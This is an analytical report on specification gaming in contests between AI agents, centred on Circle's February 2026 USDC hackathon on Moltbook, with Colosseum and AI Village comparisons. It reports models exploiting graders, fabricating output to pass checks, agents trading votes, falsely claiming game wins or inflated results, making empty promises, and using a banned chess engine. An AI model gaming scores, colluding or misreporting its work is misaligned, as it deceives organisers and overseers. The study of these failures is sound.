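# Specification gaming in contests between AI agents: rule violations, format errors and gaming of incentive rules

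## What counts as gaming a contest, and what is only a mistake

An AI agent is a program, now usually run on a language model, that takes actions by itself over many steps. It may read web pages, write and run code, post messages or fill in forms. In a contest between agents, several of them compete for a prize, a rank or a score under the same rules. The contest may be a tournament in which agents play a game against each other, or an ordinary prize competition in which the entrants are agents.

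Organisers of contests between AI agents repeatedly see agents that break the written rules, agents that submit invalid entries, and agents that score well in ways nobody wanted. An observer can easily confuse these problems, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, a clearer entry form helps an agent that misread the form, but it won't stop one that understood the form and exploited a gap in it.

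### The parts of a contest

US law sets out what a contest consists of. The statute on federal prize competitions, as published by FindLaw, requires an agency to announce the subject, the eligibility rules, how to register, the prize and the basis for choosing a winner. *broadcast contests*, guidance from the FCC, the US regulator of radio and television, has a similar list that adds entry deadlines and how to enter.

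A contest between AI agents has a task, which is the thing to make or do, and an entry format, such as a tag in a post's title, a certain file type or a notation for moves. Eligibility rules determine who may win, scoring determines how entries compare, and the prize is what the winner gets. Some contests also have incentive rules, which tie a prize, a rank or eligibility to some behaviour, such as voting on rivals' work. The grader is the code, model or person that turns an entry into a score.

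The grader deserves more attention than it gets in the legal lists, because it applies only the rules that someone has built into it or told it to apply. The written rule is what the text requires, and the enforced rule is what the system or the judges actually check. Organisers tend to think about the written rule, but an entrant's result depends on the enforced one. The specification is everything the organiser has written or coded to say what is wanted, and the intent is what the organiser hoped to achieve with it.

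### Specification gaming and reward hacking

The standard definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming*, a blog post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They define it as any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing the block was hard, so the arm learned to flip it over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. They compare this to a student who gets the right answers by copying homework but learns nothing.

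Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at an automatic score or check, though the literature uses the two terms loosely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) makes roughly this distinction, treating specification gaming as the general failure and reward hacking as the exploitation of a reward signal or a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploited evaluation. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several distinct mechanisms under the name "reward hacking", including exploiting visible tests and tampering with the environment in which the tests run, and warns against combining them into a single rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *Recent Frontier Models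 Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model under test receives no reward for its score. METR therefore takes cheating as evidence of something the model learned in training, where scores did bring reward. The same applies to contests, since winning a prize does not by itself train the agent that wins it.

The word "intended" is the harder part of the definition to apply. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the 2016 move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that startled Go experts and is now widely admired. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two ends apart. Contests make the distinction even harder to draw because they usually invite ingenuity. Whether a surprising entry is brilliant or a cheat depends on what the organiser wanted, and an organiser who decides that only after seeing the winner can classify almost any surprise as either.

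### Four questions to ask of an entry

Each entry can be classified by whether it meets the written rule, whether it passes the enforced rule, how it scores, and whether it serves the intent. A rule violation is doing something the written rules forbid or failing to do something they require. The most important classes are listed below.

| Class | Meets the written rule? | Passes the enforced rule? | Score | Serves the intent? |
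|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format error | No | No | None | Yes, or it would have |
| Unenforced violation | No | Yes | Counts as usual | Sometimes |
| Specification gaming | Yes, to the letter | Yes | High | No |

A format error is an entry or move that fails because it is not in the required form, whatever its merit. The table lists the clearest cases, in which good work was in the wrong form. An experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues shows the reverse, an entry with no substance that passed because its form was correct. They gave models a set of small tasks in text files, one of which was empty, and told them that a script would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the script, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

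The classes can overlap. If a program wins by using a banned operation that the scorer fails to detect, that is a rule violation and, with respect to the scorer, also reward hacking.

How an act is classified depends as much on the rules around it as on the act itself. For example, a museum might hold a contest for agents to describe two hundred old photographs for blind visitors, with a minimum of fifty words per description. One agent might write thirty good words about each picture and fill the rest with a stock sentence about the museum's history.

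- If the text asks only for fifty words and a script counts them, the agent meets the rule, passes and scores. The museum wanted more detail and got padding, so this is gaming.
- If the museum adds a line that every word must describe the photograph, but leaves the script as it was, the same padding becomes an unenforced violation.
- If a curator now reads the entries and throws out the padded ones, it is an ordinary rule violation that someone caught.
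- If the museum in fact welcomes the sentence about its history, but its upload form accepts such notes only in a separate column and rejects the whole file otherwise, the agent has made a format error.

The agent typed the same words each time, so a count of "cheating agents" across contests with different rules and checks partly reflects the organisers' choices.

### When a failure looks like gaming

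The four questions do not always separate gaming from a mistake, because an honest but poor entry can also meet the rule, pass the check, score well and fail the intent if the grader cannot detect the particular mistake. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built an example in which an agent must match orders against delivery records and sees a score equal to the share of listed orders marked complete. Three scripted runs, with six orders each, all reach the full score of 1.0 with only half the orders right. In one, the agent recorded all six but got three wrong. In another, it worked through three and marked all six complete. In the third, it worked through three and deleted the other three from the list.

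All three runs have the same score, and it is equally far from the truth in each. Kezendirane separates them by undoing the suspicious act and recalculating the score. Removing the unsupported completion marks, or restoring the deleted orders, lowers the score to 0.5. The run with honest mistakes keeps its 1.0 because nothing in it was inflating the score. Asking whether an entry would have done worse without the odd thing the agent did is a useful test for contests generally.

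In a hackathon for agents run by the payments company Circle in February 2026, some agents entered their projects in prize categories they had made up. Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) reports that such invalid posts had "no obvious incentive" under the rules, and Circle's *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) reports that only entries that met the requirements were considered. An entry would therefore have had a better chance in a real category. Gaming means gaining an advantage while keeping to the letter of the specification, and inventing a category does neither. If the project was a serious one, the invented category is a format error, although people tend to call it gaming.

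As in the museum example, whether the invented category counts as gaming or a mistake depends on the check. If the organiser's software had awarded a prize for every category name it found, an agent that invented a category would have won as the only entrant, and the invention would have been an effective exploit.

### Five explanations for the same act

None of these classes depends on motive. Two government bodies that test AI models also leave motive out of their definitions of cheating, though the definitions differ. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test should measure and how it was built, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. A fuller account from NIST, the centre's parent agency, states that the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating, and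 that the centre does not try to work out what the model understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, includes any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, also without implying an intent to deceive. The British definition therefore covers rule-breaking of any kind, while the American one covers it only when it makes the measurement less valid.

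That is enough to judge whether a score is valid, but writing better rules also requires knowing the cause, because the remedy depends on it. Any given case has at least five possible explanations.

An agent may fail to do what a rule requires because it can't, or because it doesn't understand the rule. It may also understand the rule but lose track of it, which is inattention, or know that an act is unwanted and do it for the score, which is deliberate exploitation. METR attributes the older examples to a lack of understanding, saying that a program that steered a racing boat in circles to collect points had no idea what a boat race was. METR also asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether a plan it had just produced for cheating on a programming task matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its actions had been fine.

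Breaking a rule through inattention can look the same as breaking it to exploit the scorer. In one METR task, the instructions allow only a small set of operations. Models often use forbidden ones, and the scorer often fails to detect this, frequently resulting in a very high score. METR left this task out of its account of reward hacking because it could not tell whether the models had learned a trick or had forgotten the instruction.

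The rule itself may be ambiguous. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play word games and puzzles next to a file system in which the solution was hidden. The prompt for the word game Wordle did not forbid reading other files, and the designers left it vague on purpose because real instructions never list everything that is off limits. A model that opens the file could therefore be cheating or only looking around. Roth and colleagues lean towards cheating, partly because a model that has done it once almost always does it again, and partly because in some reasoning logs models acknowledge the rules first. The repetition makes accident unlikely, but it is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because an agent convinced that the files were allowed would also keep opening them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have a better answer to the same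 worry about their own tasks, which is that in most of them at least one model rarely exploits the flaw. This suggests that a reader can work out the intended behaviour.

Lastly, a human may be steering the agent. This is a particular concern on Moltbook, the social network for agents where the February hackathon took place. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners there write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, so a harmful post may not reflect anything the agent arrived at by itself. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. Agents on the platform wake at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean, and took a low ratio as a sign of autonomy and a high one as a sign of human intervention. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts,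 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Posting can be irregular for other reasons, such as unreliable hosting, and the figures cover the whole platform rather than the contest. Still, they suggest that we can't assume a Moltbook post was the agent's own choice.

If an agent is exploiting a rule, violations should be common where they benefit it and rare where they don't, and they should fade once the organiser closes the loophole. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that every report state whether the behaviour continued after the fix. An agent that cannot follow a rule will break it whether or not doing so helps. Rewording the rule should reduce violations caused by ambiguity, and a reminder at the right moment should reduce those caused by inattention. Asking the agent is of limited use, because AISI found that models did not consistently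 admit to attempted cheating when asked, called it wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A log in which the model calls its own plan cheating is good evidence of exploitation, but the absence of such a log is only weak evidence that the violation was a mistake.

Sources differ in how much they can show about whether a behaviour is gaming or a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who were mostly studying something else. Field reports like these show that a behaviour occurs without anyone staging it, but not how often. Logs of whole tournaments record every move, legal or not, so they can show how often it occurs, but they usually do not reveal the motive. Experiments can vary the wording, the check or the stakes one at a time, but a model may recognise the setting as artificial.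 Theory can show which rules leave room for gaming regardless of the entrants. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable if pursuing it can lower the true reward.

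## An organiser's report: the USDC hackathon of February 2026

A hackathon is a short contest to build software. From 3 to 8 February 2026, Circle held one in which AI agents were supposed to do everything, including the judging. They built projects, posted them, and voted on each other's work to choose the winners. The prize pool was $30,000 in USDC, a digital token that Circle designed to keep a stable value. Colosseum held another hackathon for agents in the same month.

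Circle announced the winners on 11 February and published a longer analysis of the agents' behaviour on 10 March. Circle's instructions to the agents are also still available, so readers can compare what Circle asked for with what the agents did and with how Circle explained the difference.

### OpenClaw, Moltbook and the prize

Circle aimed the contest at agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on its owner's computer and lets a language model use messaging apps and other tools. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw works. A gateway manages the connections and runs the tools. Skill files are text files that tell the agent how to do particular tasks. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist.

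The contest took place on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only agents are supposed to post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it in late January with the help of his own OpenClaw agent, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. An agent joins by installing Moltbook's skill file, which adds a step to the heartbeat checklist telling the agent to fetch the latest instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. Many agents on the site were therefore already following a stranger's instructions several times a day when the hackathon gave them more.

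Circle's *OpenClaw USDC Hackathon on Moltbook* (2026) announced three prize categories, called tracks. Agentic Commerce was for ways agents could trade using USDC, Best OpenClaw Skill was for new abilities for OpenClaw agents, and Most Novel Smart Contract was for new kinds of programs that run on a blockchain. The winners were ClawRouter, which lets agents pay for their own use of language models; ClawShield, which scans skill files for code that steals passwords; and MoltDAO, a system in which agents vote on proposals. Circle's staff did not judge the contest, but some of the entries impressed them. The contest produced real software as well as the failures described below.

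### The rules and Circle's reasons for them

Circle lists three rules, which it put both in its opening post on Moltbook and in a skill file for the contest:

- An entrant had to choose one of the three tracks.
- It had to vote for five other projects, at least one day after the contest's start date.
- It had to use the set format for both entries and votes.

Circle gives three reasons for the rules as a whole. It wanted to get agents to discuss a wide range of entries, to see how well they could follow instructions with several parts, and to avoid a deadlock between submitting and voting. Circle doesn't explain the deadlock, but the worry was probably that an agent trying to finish everything at once on the first day would get stuck because there would be almost nothing to vote for. Circle was also curious whether agents would keep returning to Moltbook to vote, perhaps using the heartbeat.

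The hackathon was therefore partly a test of whether agents follow instructions. This gave Circle a reason to require several steps over several days, whereas an organiser who only wanted good projects would have made entering as easy as possible. A high failure rate in such a contest is weaker evidence about agents in general than it would be under the simplest rules Circle could have set.

The voting rule is an incentive rule. Circle adds that entrants had to vote from the same Moltbook account they used to submit their entry, and that an entry missing any requirement could not win, however popular it was.

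### What went wrong

Circle counted 204 submissions, 9,712 comments and 1,851 votes. Of the votes, 1,352 went to valid submissions and 499 (27%) went to invalid ones. If each submission had come from a different agent and each agent had cast its five votes, the total would have been 1,020. The actual total was far higher, so there was no overall shortage of votes, even though some entrants didn't cast theirs.

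The most common problem was the header. Every title had to begin with "#USDCHackathon ProjectSubmission" and a track tag. Many posts had a project title but no header, and one agent wrote the header outside the title. Other agents used the header correctly but named a track that did not exist, often one that matched their project's subject.

Many agents with top projects used the correct format but did not cast the required votes for five other projects. According to Circle, some of these projects would have won if their agents had followed all the rules. Some agents that missed the requirement had voted for themselves, or several times for the same project, so they evidently knew how to vote.

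Agents also advertised entries under rival projects and in separate posts. Some offered to vote for any project whose agent voted for theirs, which helps both sides at the expense of everyone else. One of these posts drew 99 comments. Circle also mentions that some agents tried to send tokens to the agent running the hackathon. It gives no details, so these could have been bribes, misdirected payments or something else.

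The table applies the four questions from the previous section to each of these behaviours.

| What the agent did | Meets the written rule? | Passes the enforced rule? | Score | Serves the intent? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out or misplaced the header | No | No | None | Often, apart from the format | Format error |
| Invented a track | No | No | None | Often, apart from the format | Format error |
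| Cast too few votes for others | No | No | Votes received, but no prize | Only in part | Rule violation |
| Voted for itself | Yes | Unclear | Higher if the vote counted | No | Gaming if the vote counted |
| Voted repeatedly for one project | Yes | Probably not | Probably unchanged | No | Mistake or failed gaming |
| Traded votes | Depends on the version | Yes | Higher | No | Gaming or unenforced violation |

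Circle asked agents to vote for five *other* projects but did not forbid them to vote for their own. It doesn't report whether it counted these self-votes. If it did, an agent could game the contest by raising its own total without breaking a rule. Circle gives its totals as "unique" votes, which suggests that it removed repeated votes for the same project.

The 499 votes for invalid submissions are a different kind of problem, because the voters broke no rule. Circle asked them to check that a project's contract existed, that they could open its code and that any live service responded, but not to check the header or the track. The voters seem to have judged the projects and ignored these formal requirements, as a human judge might have done. It isn't clear whether a vote for an invalid project counted towards the five votes an agent needed to be eligible for a prize. If it did not, an agent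 could have voted in good faith for five good projects and still have been ineligible because of other agents' format errors.

### The skill file as a specification

The skill file contained the detailed rules, but agents did not all have the same version. The copy on ClawHub, the public registry from which OpenClaw users install skills, is *Usdc Hackathon* version 1.0.15, one of 16 versions. A third-party site has an older text from the contest's first day, *Crypto Hackathon*, which it credits to a user called swairshah (2026). The two texts have the same header, dates, judging criteria and five-vote rule.

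The older text allowed agents to put a finished project on a real blockchain, while the later one restricts them to test networks, where tokens have no value. The later text also has a new section on untrusted content, which tells agents to ignore any submission that asks them to vote for a particular project. The registry does not show when Circle added this section, so Circle may have done so during the contest or after it.

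Whether the vote exchanges broke a rule depends on which version of the contest rules applied. Circle writes that it did not prevent the exchanges in the rules, which is true of the older text, so under that text they count as gaming. The later text requires agents to base their votes solely on the judging criteria, so an agent that trades votes violates it, though nothing checked for such trades.

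Some of the requirements were not in the main skill file, so an agent that read only that file would have missed them. The file refers agents to a separate guide for each track. ClawHub's *Usdc Hackathon* (2026), a security audit of the skill, quotes one such requirement, that other agents be able to interact easily with the live project.

#### Headers and track names

Circle used more than one set of names for the tracks. In the announcement they were Agentic Commerce, Best OpenClaw Skill and Most Novel Smart Contract, but the header tags were AgenticCommerce, Skill and SmartContract. An agent that wrote "Best OpenClaw Skill" in its title might therefore have had an invalid entry even though it used the track's official name.

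The skill file lists the track names and tags side by side, so an agent that read it had the information it needed. Circle's announcement links to the skill but contains neither the header nor the five-vote rule. Reading only the announcement could explain missing headers, missing votes and wrongly written track names, but it can't explain the error Circle describes, which is a track that matches none of the names.

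The placeholder in the header may explain that error better. The ClawHub text gives the header as "#USDCHackathon ProjectSubmission [Track]" and lists the three tags that may replace the bracketed word. In the template for votes, further down, square brackets mark places where the agent should write about the project in its own words. An agent that read the header's brackets the same way would make up a track name to suit its project, which is what Circle saw. This is only a guess, because the agent would also have had to overlook the permitted tags, which come directly after the header template.

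A misplaced header is easier to explain than a missing one. The instructions first call for a post "starting with the submission header" and only then specify that the header belongs in the title. In a vote, the header goes at the start of the comment's text. An agent could easily have put the project header at the start of the post's text too, but the wording gives it no reason to omit the header.

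Circle's accounts also disagree about how many tracks an agent could enter. According to the March analysis, agents chose one of the three tracks, but the skill file and the February report allowed them to enter more than one. None of the reported errors seems to come from this disagreement, but an agent that saw both versions could not have known which applied.

#### Votes and voting times

The skill file states the five-vote rule twice. The section on voting requires votes on at least five "other unique projects", but the list of rules near the end requires only votes on at least five projects. An agent relying on the list could reasonably count its own project as one of the five, which might explain some agents' votes for their own projects. The shorter wording does not explain five votes for the same project, or an agent that voted only once.

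Under the file's rules, an agent also may not vote for a project that scores below 15 out of 25 on Circle's five criteria, or whose proof it cannot verify. An agent that followed this rule might have found fewer than five eligible projects among those it had read, but it could have kept looking through the 204 submissions. The rule therefore probably doesn't explain why an agent would vote several times for one project.

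Circle's March report requires votes to be cast at least a day after the start date. The skill file opens voting at 9:00 a.m. Pacific time on 4 February, the day after the contest began, so the two rules agree if "a day" means a calendar day. They may conflict if it means 24 hours, because Arc House's listing for the event, *OpenClaw USDC Hackathon on Moltbooks*, gives a start time of 5:00 p.m. on 3 February. On that reading, an agent that voted in the first eight hours after the skill file's opening time followed the file but broke the March rule. Circle probably used the file's opening time, since no other source gives an exact one.

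A more serious trap is that the file allows agents to vote before or after submitting a project, but votes cast before the opening time do not count. An agent that posted its project and cast five votes in the same session on the first evening would have believed it was finished, but none of its votes would have been valid. Moltbook would have accepted the votes without warning because they were ordinary comments. Circle doesn't report how many votes came too early.

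#### Strict rules without an error message

The same is true of the whole specification. Moltbook published posts with or without the header, and an agent that had cast only two votes received no reminder. Most comments did not follow the recommended format or scoring either, though Circle notes that it did not enforce these. Circle applied its eligibility rules strictly when it chose the winners, but by then agents could no longer correct anything.

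Some evidence suggests that this matters on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instruction files from 41 archived snapshots, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after them. Limits that the software enforced, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic, for example, had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the heartbeat checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads.

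If the agents in the hackathon behaved like the others on the site, many may have failed to vote because they didn't return after posting their projects. Posting takes one session, but voting on other projects a day later requires another visit, and Circle's skill file has no step that adds this visit to the heartbeat. The evidence is indirect, since the study covers the whole site over 40 days in which much else was changing, and most of its agents had no prize to gain by coming back. This explanation also doesn't fully account for the entrants that voted for themselves. Circle takes those votes as a sign that agents could return to the site after submitting, but an agent could also have voted for its own project immediately after posting it. The times of the votes would show which happened.

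### Did the agents rationalise the rules?

One of Circle's main conclusions is that "agents rationalize instructions instead of following them". This means that an agent understands an instruction but finds a reason to do something else. A log in which an agent considered the three tracks and then justified choosing a fourth would be good evidence of this. Circle published no such logs and bases its analysis on posts, comments and votes, which show what an agent did but rarely why.

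Circle is more careful earlier in the report. It suggests that an agent that invented a track may have been rationalising a better fit or may have ignored the guidelines. Because agents had no obvious incentive to make invalid posts, it concludes that some probably had trouble following directions. The final list of takeaways omits this explanation, although nothing in between rules it out.

The remark about incentives is a better guide than the conclusion. A missing header and an invented track both hurt an entry's chances, but the strongest evidence is that some top projects lost because their agents had not cast five votes. An agent trying to win by any available means would have cast them, since voting took only a few comments and the prize depended on it. These failures look much more like incapacity, misunderstanding or inattention than exploitation, although Circle's data can't show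 which of the three was responsible.

Circle's main argument against blaming the instructions is that many agents submitted correctly, so the instructions must have been reasonably clear. This shows that some agents could follow them, but the agents that failed may have used weaker models or an older copy of the skill. Some owners may also have shown their agents only the announcement, so those agents may never have read the instructions, however clear they were.

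Circle also found that invalid posts increased relative to valid submissions as the contest went on. The invalid group includes off-topic posts as well as faulty entries, so part of the increase may be spam rather than growing carelessness among agents. The more capable agents may also have entered early. Later entrants may also have copied others' mistakes, since the later version of the skill advises agents to browse existing submissions before deciding what to build, and an agent that did so would have seen a growing number of posts with bad headers.

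Vote exchanges need a separate explanation because they clearly benefit the agent. Circle's conclusion that agents "both collude and compete" fits these incentives well, but it is hard to know whether an agent or a person had the idea to trade votes.

### How much of it was people?

Circle suggests that a person may have been operating the account behind the vote exchange post or steering the agent. Part of Circle's evidence comes from a test in which its researchers asked chatbots to write a similar comment. Some models refused, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, wrote one but warned that it might break the contest rules.

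The test is weak evidence for that. Some models did write the comment, so a model could have written the original. Circle doesn't report how often it tried each model, and nobody knows which models the entrants were using. A chatbot answering a single request is also in a different position from an agent with its owner's instructions, a project to promote and a prize to win. A model might refuse when a stranger asks it to arrange a vote swap and still propose one in the middle of a long task, or the other way round.

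The other piece of evidence is the most upvoted comment on the original hackathon post, the opening of the script of the 2007 animated film *Bee Movie*. People have pasted this text into online discussions for years as a joke, and Circle thinks a person probably did so here. That seems likely, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the entries or offered to trade votes.

The evidence about Moltbook as a whole is stronger. In late January, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook fixed the database flaw on 1 February, two days before the hackathon began. But Wiz also showed that a person could post as an agent without using this flaw, by sending an ordinary web request.

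*When Agents Talk*, whose data cover the whole contest, describes a puzzle that accounts had to solve before posting, and notes that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model. Circle's skill file contained the exact web request for submitting a project, so anyone with an account's key could have copied it and entered without an agent. On 6 February, during the contest, the Associated Press (2026) reported that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI on the site.

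The timing of the contest may have made human involvement more likely. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and returned on 3 February, the day the hackathon started. All the agents had lost their access keys, so their owners had to reconnect them by hand. Li found irregular posting times, a likely sign of human intervention, in 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% before the shutdown to 28.0% afterwards. Li attributes this rise to owners with something to sell returning first. Owners may have driven the activity in the first hours, but they probably did not drive the contest as a whole, since Li classes 47.9% of accounts as autonomous between 3 and 6 February, compared with 9.2% just before the shutdown.

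Offers to trade votes also appeared outside the hackathon. Li found 118 identical posts headed "Karma for Karma", karma being the points an account receives from upvotes. All of them came from accounts with very irregular timing, which suggests that a person, or a person's script, was behind them. An agent that proposed a vote exchange in the hackathon could have picked up the idea from posts like these, or its owner could have told it to, and the offer would look the same in either case.

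Bulk commenting also casts doubt on Circle's count of comments. On 5 February, in the middle of the contest, four accounts posted about 118,000 comments on Moltbook, mostly on new posts with few upvotes. Many hackathon entries would have fitted that description. Circle doesn't report whether any of its 9,712 comments came from those accounts, or whether it filtered out spam. It argues that agents which commented without voting were doing genuine technical evaluation. Some may have been, since Circle read comments about technical features, but the number of comments is poor evidence of this. Across Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection to the original post in 64.6% of the cases they analysed.

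Even the agents that worked properly had human owners. Arc House's *USDC OpenClaw Hackathon Winner Spotlight* presents ClawRouter as a BlockRunAI project and advertises a livestream in which two people explain its design. This doesn't show that a person wrote the entry or cast its votes, but it does show that an owner could have an interest in the result and that "agents only" described who was supposed to post.

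Human involvement seems most likely in the vote exchanges and the advertising, because a person who wanted the prize had a reason to do both. It could also explain some of the format errors. An owner may have skimmed the announcement and told an agent to enter, and the agent may then have left out a header without either of them trying to get around a rule.

### The missing data

Circle did not publish a count for each type of error, so readers cannot tell how many agents invented tracks, or whether this was more common than missing headers or incomplete voting. Circle also did not give the number of separate accounts that entered, so one owner with many badly configured agents could be responsible for a large share of the invalid posts. Its reports do not explain how it checked whether an entry was valid, for example whether a tag with a space in it passed.

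The reports also omit the models' names, the agents' prompts and the files in which owners set the agents' behaviour. If the errors came mostly from a few weaker models, the likely cause would be a lack of ability. If they came from accounts that had never loaded the skill file, Circle's rules had not reached those entrants, and better wording would not have helped. For the vote exchanges, the most useful record would be the owner's instructions to the agent just before it made the offer.

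## Three other contests among deployed agents

Three other contests fill some of the gaps in Circle's data. Colosseum, which organises hackathons for the Solana blockchain, took entries through software that can reject faulty ones. In the AI Village, readers know which model runs each agent and can look up what it wrote. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing shops, and the test's short instruction is public.

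### Colosseum's Solana hackathon

Colosseum scheduled its contest for 2 to 12 February 2026, overlapping with Circle's. Agents would write the code, people would vote, and judges would award prizes worth $100,000 in USDC. Colosseum later added six required fields to the entry form, including a business model and a description of the first user, and moved the deadline to 13 February to give agents time to fill them in.

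Agents entered through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send structured requests to another. According to Colosseum's skill file, each part of an entry had its own labelled field, and the agent chose one to three tags from a list of 14. A project began as a draft, which the agent submitted with a separate request and could keep correcting until the deadline.

This removes most of the format errors in Circle's contest, where agents misplaced a header and invented tracks. An API entry has no header to misplace, and the software can immediately reject an unlisted tag with an error code, while the agent can still correct the entry. Agents could also request their status at any time and receive a list of next steps.

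Colosseum wanted each entrant to describe a specific first user, but an API can check only that a field contains text, so an invented user would have passed as easily as a real one. Colosseum's *Agent Hackathon* states that agents must write all the code. The software couldn't enforce this rule either, because a request looks the same whoever wrote the project behind it. Owners could "configure and run" their agents, and only a judge could decide when configuring had turned into developing.

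The API also made new errors possible. Agents had to send requests to a different address from the website's, and they saw their access key only once. When Colosseum replaced one of the fields, requests that used the old name began to fail, so an agent with an outdated copy of the rules would have found out immediately that something was wrong, unlike in Circle's contest.

#### Votes and promises

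Colosseum didn't require entrants to vote. Votes only made projects more visible, including to the judges, and didn't decide the winners. Colosseum threatened to disqualify anyone who offered rewards for votes or organised voting campaigns.

Some agents asked for votes anyway. Less than two hours before the deadline, Claude-the-Romulan reported in *Day 11 — Final Hours* that its gambling project had 31 votes, and asked for more. It also gave other agents a ready-made command for voting. Another agent, Dexter, posted a similar request and command 27 minutes later. Neither offered anything in return, so this was probably ordinary campaigning within the rules. But a command is a more troubling form of advertising when the readers are agents, since some may simply run it.

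Claude-the-Romulan also admitted to making empty promises. Its automated reply program had posted 97 comments with promise-like language to 44 other agents, such as offers to build something together, and had delivered nothing by the ninth day. The agent then claimed in the post that it had dealt with every promise, but the categories it listed add up to 42 items, which matches neither the 97 comments nor the 44 agents. The admission is credible because it is embarrassing, but the account of the repairs is weaker evidence because the agent cites its own honesty in the same post as a reason to vote for the project.

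Colosseum had encouraged this sort of activity by advising agents to comment on each other's threads and telling them that those who engaged broadly tended to attract the best teammates. A program that replies every 15 minutes can follow that advice without keeping track of what it has offered. Losing track of earlier offers explains the result at least as well as a plan to gain goodwill with little effort, although the result looks like specification gaming.

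The forum shows what agents posted, but not which requests the API refused, so it can't show how many format errors the API prevented. It also doesn't show which votes Colosseum threw out or whether agents traded votes in private.

### The AI Village

The organisation Sage runs the AI Village, where agents built on models from several companies each have a computer and internet access, and share a group chat. Staff give them a new goal every few weeks, and some of the goals are contests. Sage publishes a page about each goal on its website, AI Digest. Language models write the summaries on those pages, and comparing the summaries with staff posts reveals serious mistakes.

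#### False victories in the games contest

In August 2025, seven agents had a week to complete as many games as they could. According to the opening message, included in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), the winner would be the agent that had "demonstrated the most impressive game-playing skills". The message also included the rule "No cheating!" but did not define cheating.

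In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith reports that no agent won a game, but two said they had. Claude Opus 4.1 said it had won Mahjong Solitaire without matching any tiles, and Claude Opus 4 said it had won Minesweeper after flagging four of the ten mines.

Binksmith, who works on the project, finds it very hard to say whether these claims were honest. Opus 4 often misread the board in other games too. In an earlier contest to sell merchandise, it reported twice its real sales, apparently because it had misread a dashboard, though it had the most sales anyway. But Binksmith's impression is that agents imagine success much more often than failure, which random misreading wouldn't produce. A model that expects to succeed might read an unclear screen as a win without meaning to deceive anyone. That doesn't explain why Opus 4 claimed, while working on a previous goal, to have completed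 95 benchmark tests when it had done only a small part of the work for many of them.

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that Sage's staff later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of intent and found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. The review wasn't limited to contests. Summaries can also leave out such statements, so 64 is better read as a minimum than as a rate.

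Other failures in the games contest had no plausible strategic purpose. Grok 4 couldn't compete properly because it struggled to write commands in the format its tools required. OpenAI's o3 spent nearly the whole week looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist.

#### Chess with outside help

In December 2025 the agents held a chess tournament on the website Lichess. According to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, the site bans computer-assisted players, but the organiser let the agents go ahead as long as they played only each other. This left unclear whether an agent was allowed to get its moves from a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves.

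Some agents used Stockfish, a powerful free chess engine. Tekofsky reports that the only checkmates came from these agents and that DeepSeek-V3.2 won the tournament with the engine's help. The Claude agents refused to use it. Read strictly, the organiser's exception only let agents play each other, so using an engine broke the rules. But an agent could have reasoned that running programs is how agents normally work. Tekofsky treats the engine use as gaming and lists it among the incidents that showed a need for more oversight.

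Many agents had switched to the Lichess API because they kept clicking on the wrong squares. This solved the format problem, but it probably also made it easier to use a chess engine, since a program can send moves from any source. Lichess can check that a move is legal, but not whether the agent or an engine chose it.

The model-written summaries missed much of this, as the table shows.

| Event | Model-written summary | Staff account |
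|---|---|---|
| Mahjong Solitaire | Opus 4.1 finished the game | It never matched a pair |
| Minesweeper | Opus 4 won in 108 seconds | It had flagged four of ten mines |
| Games contest | Opus 4.1 was the likely winner | Opus 4 was the most impressive, with no games won |
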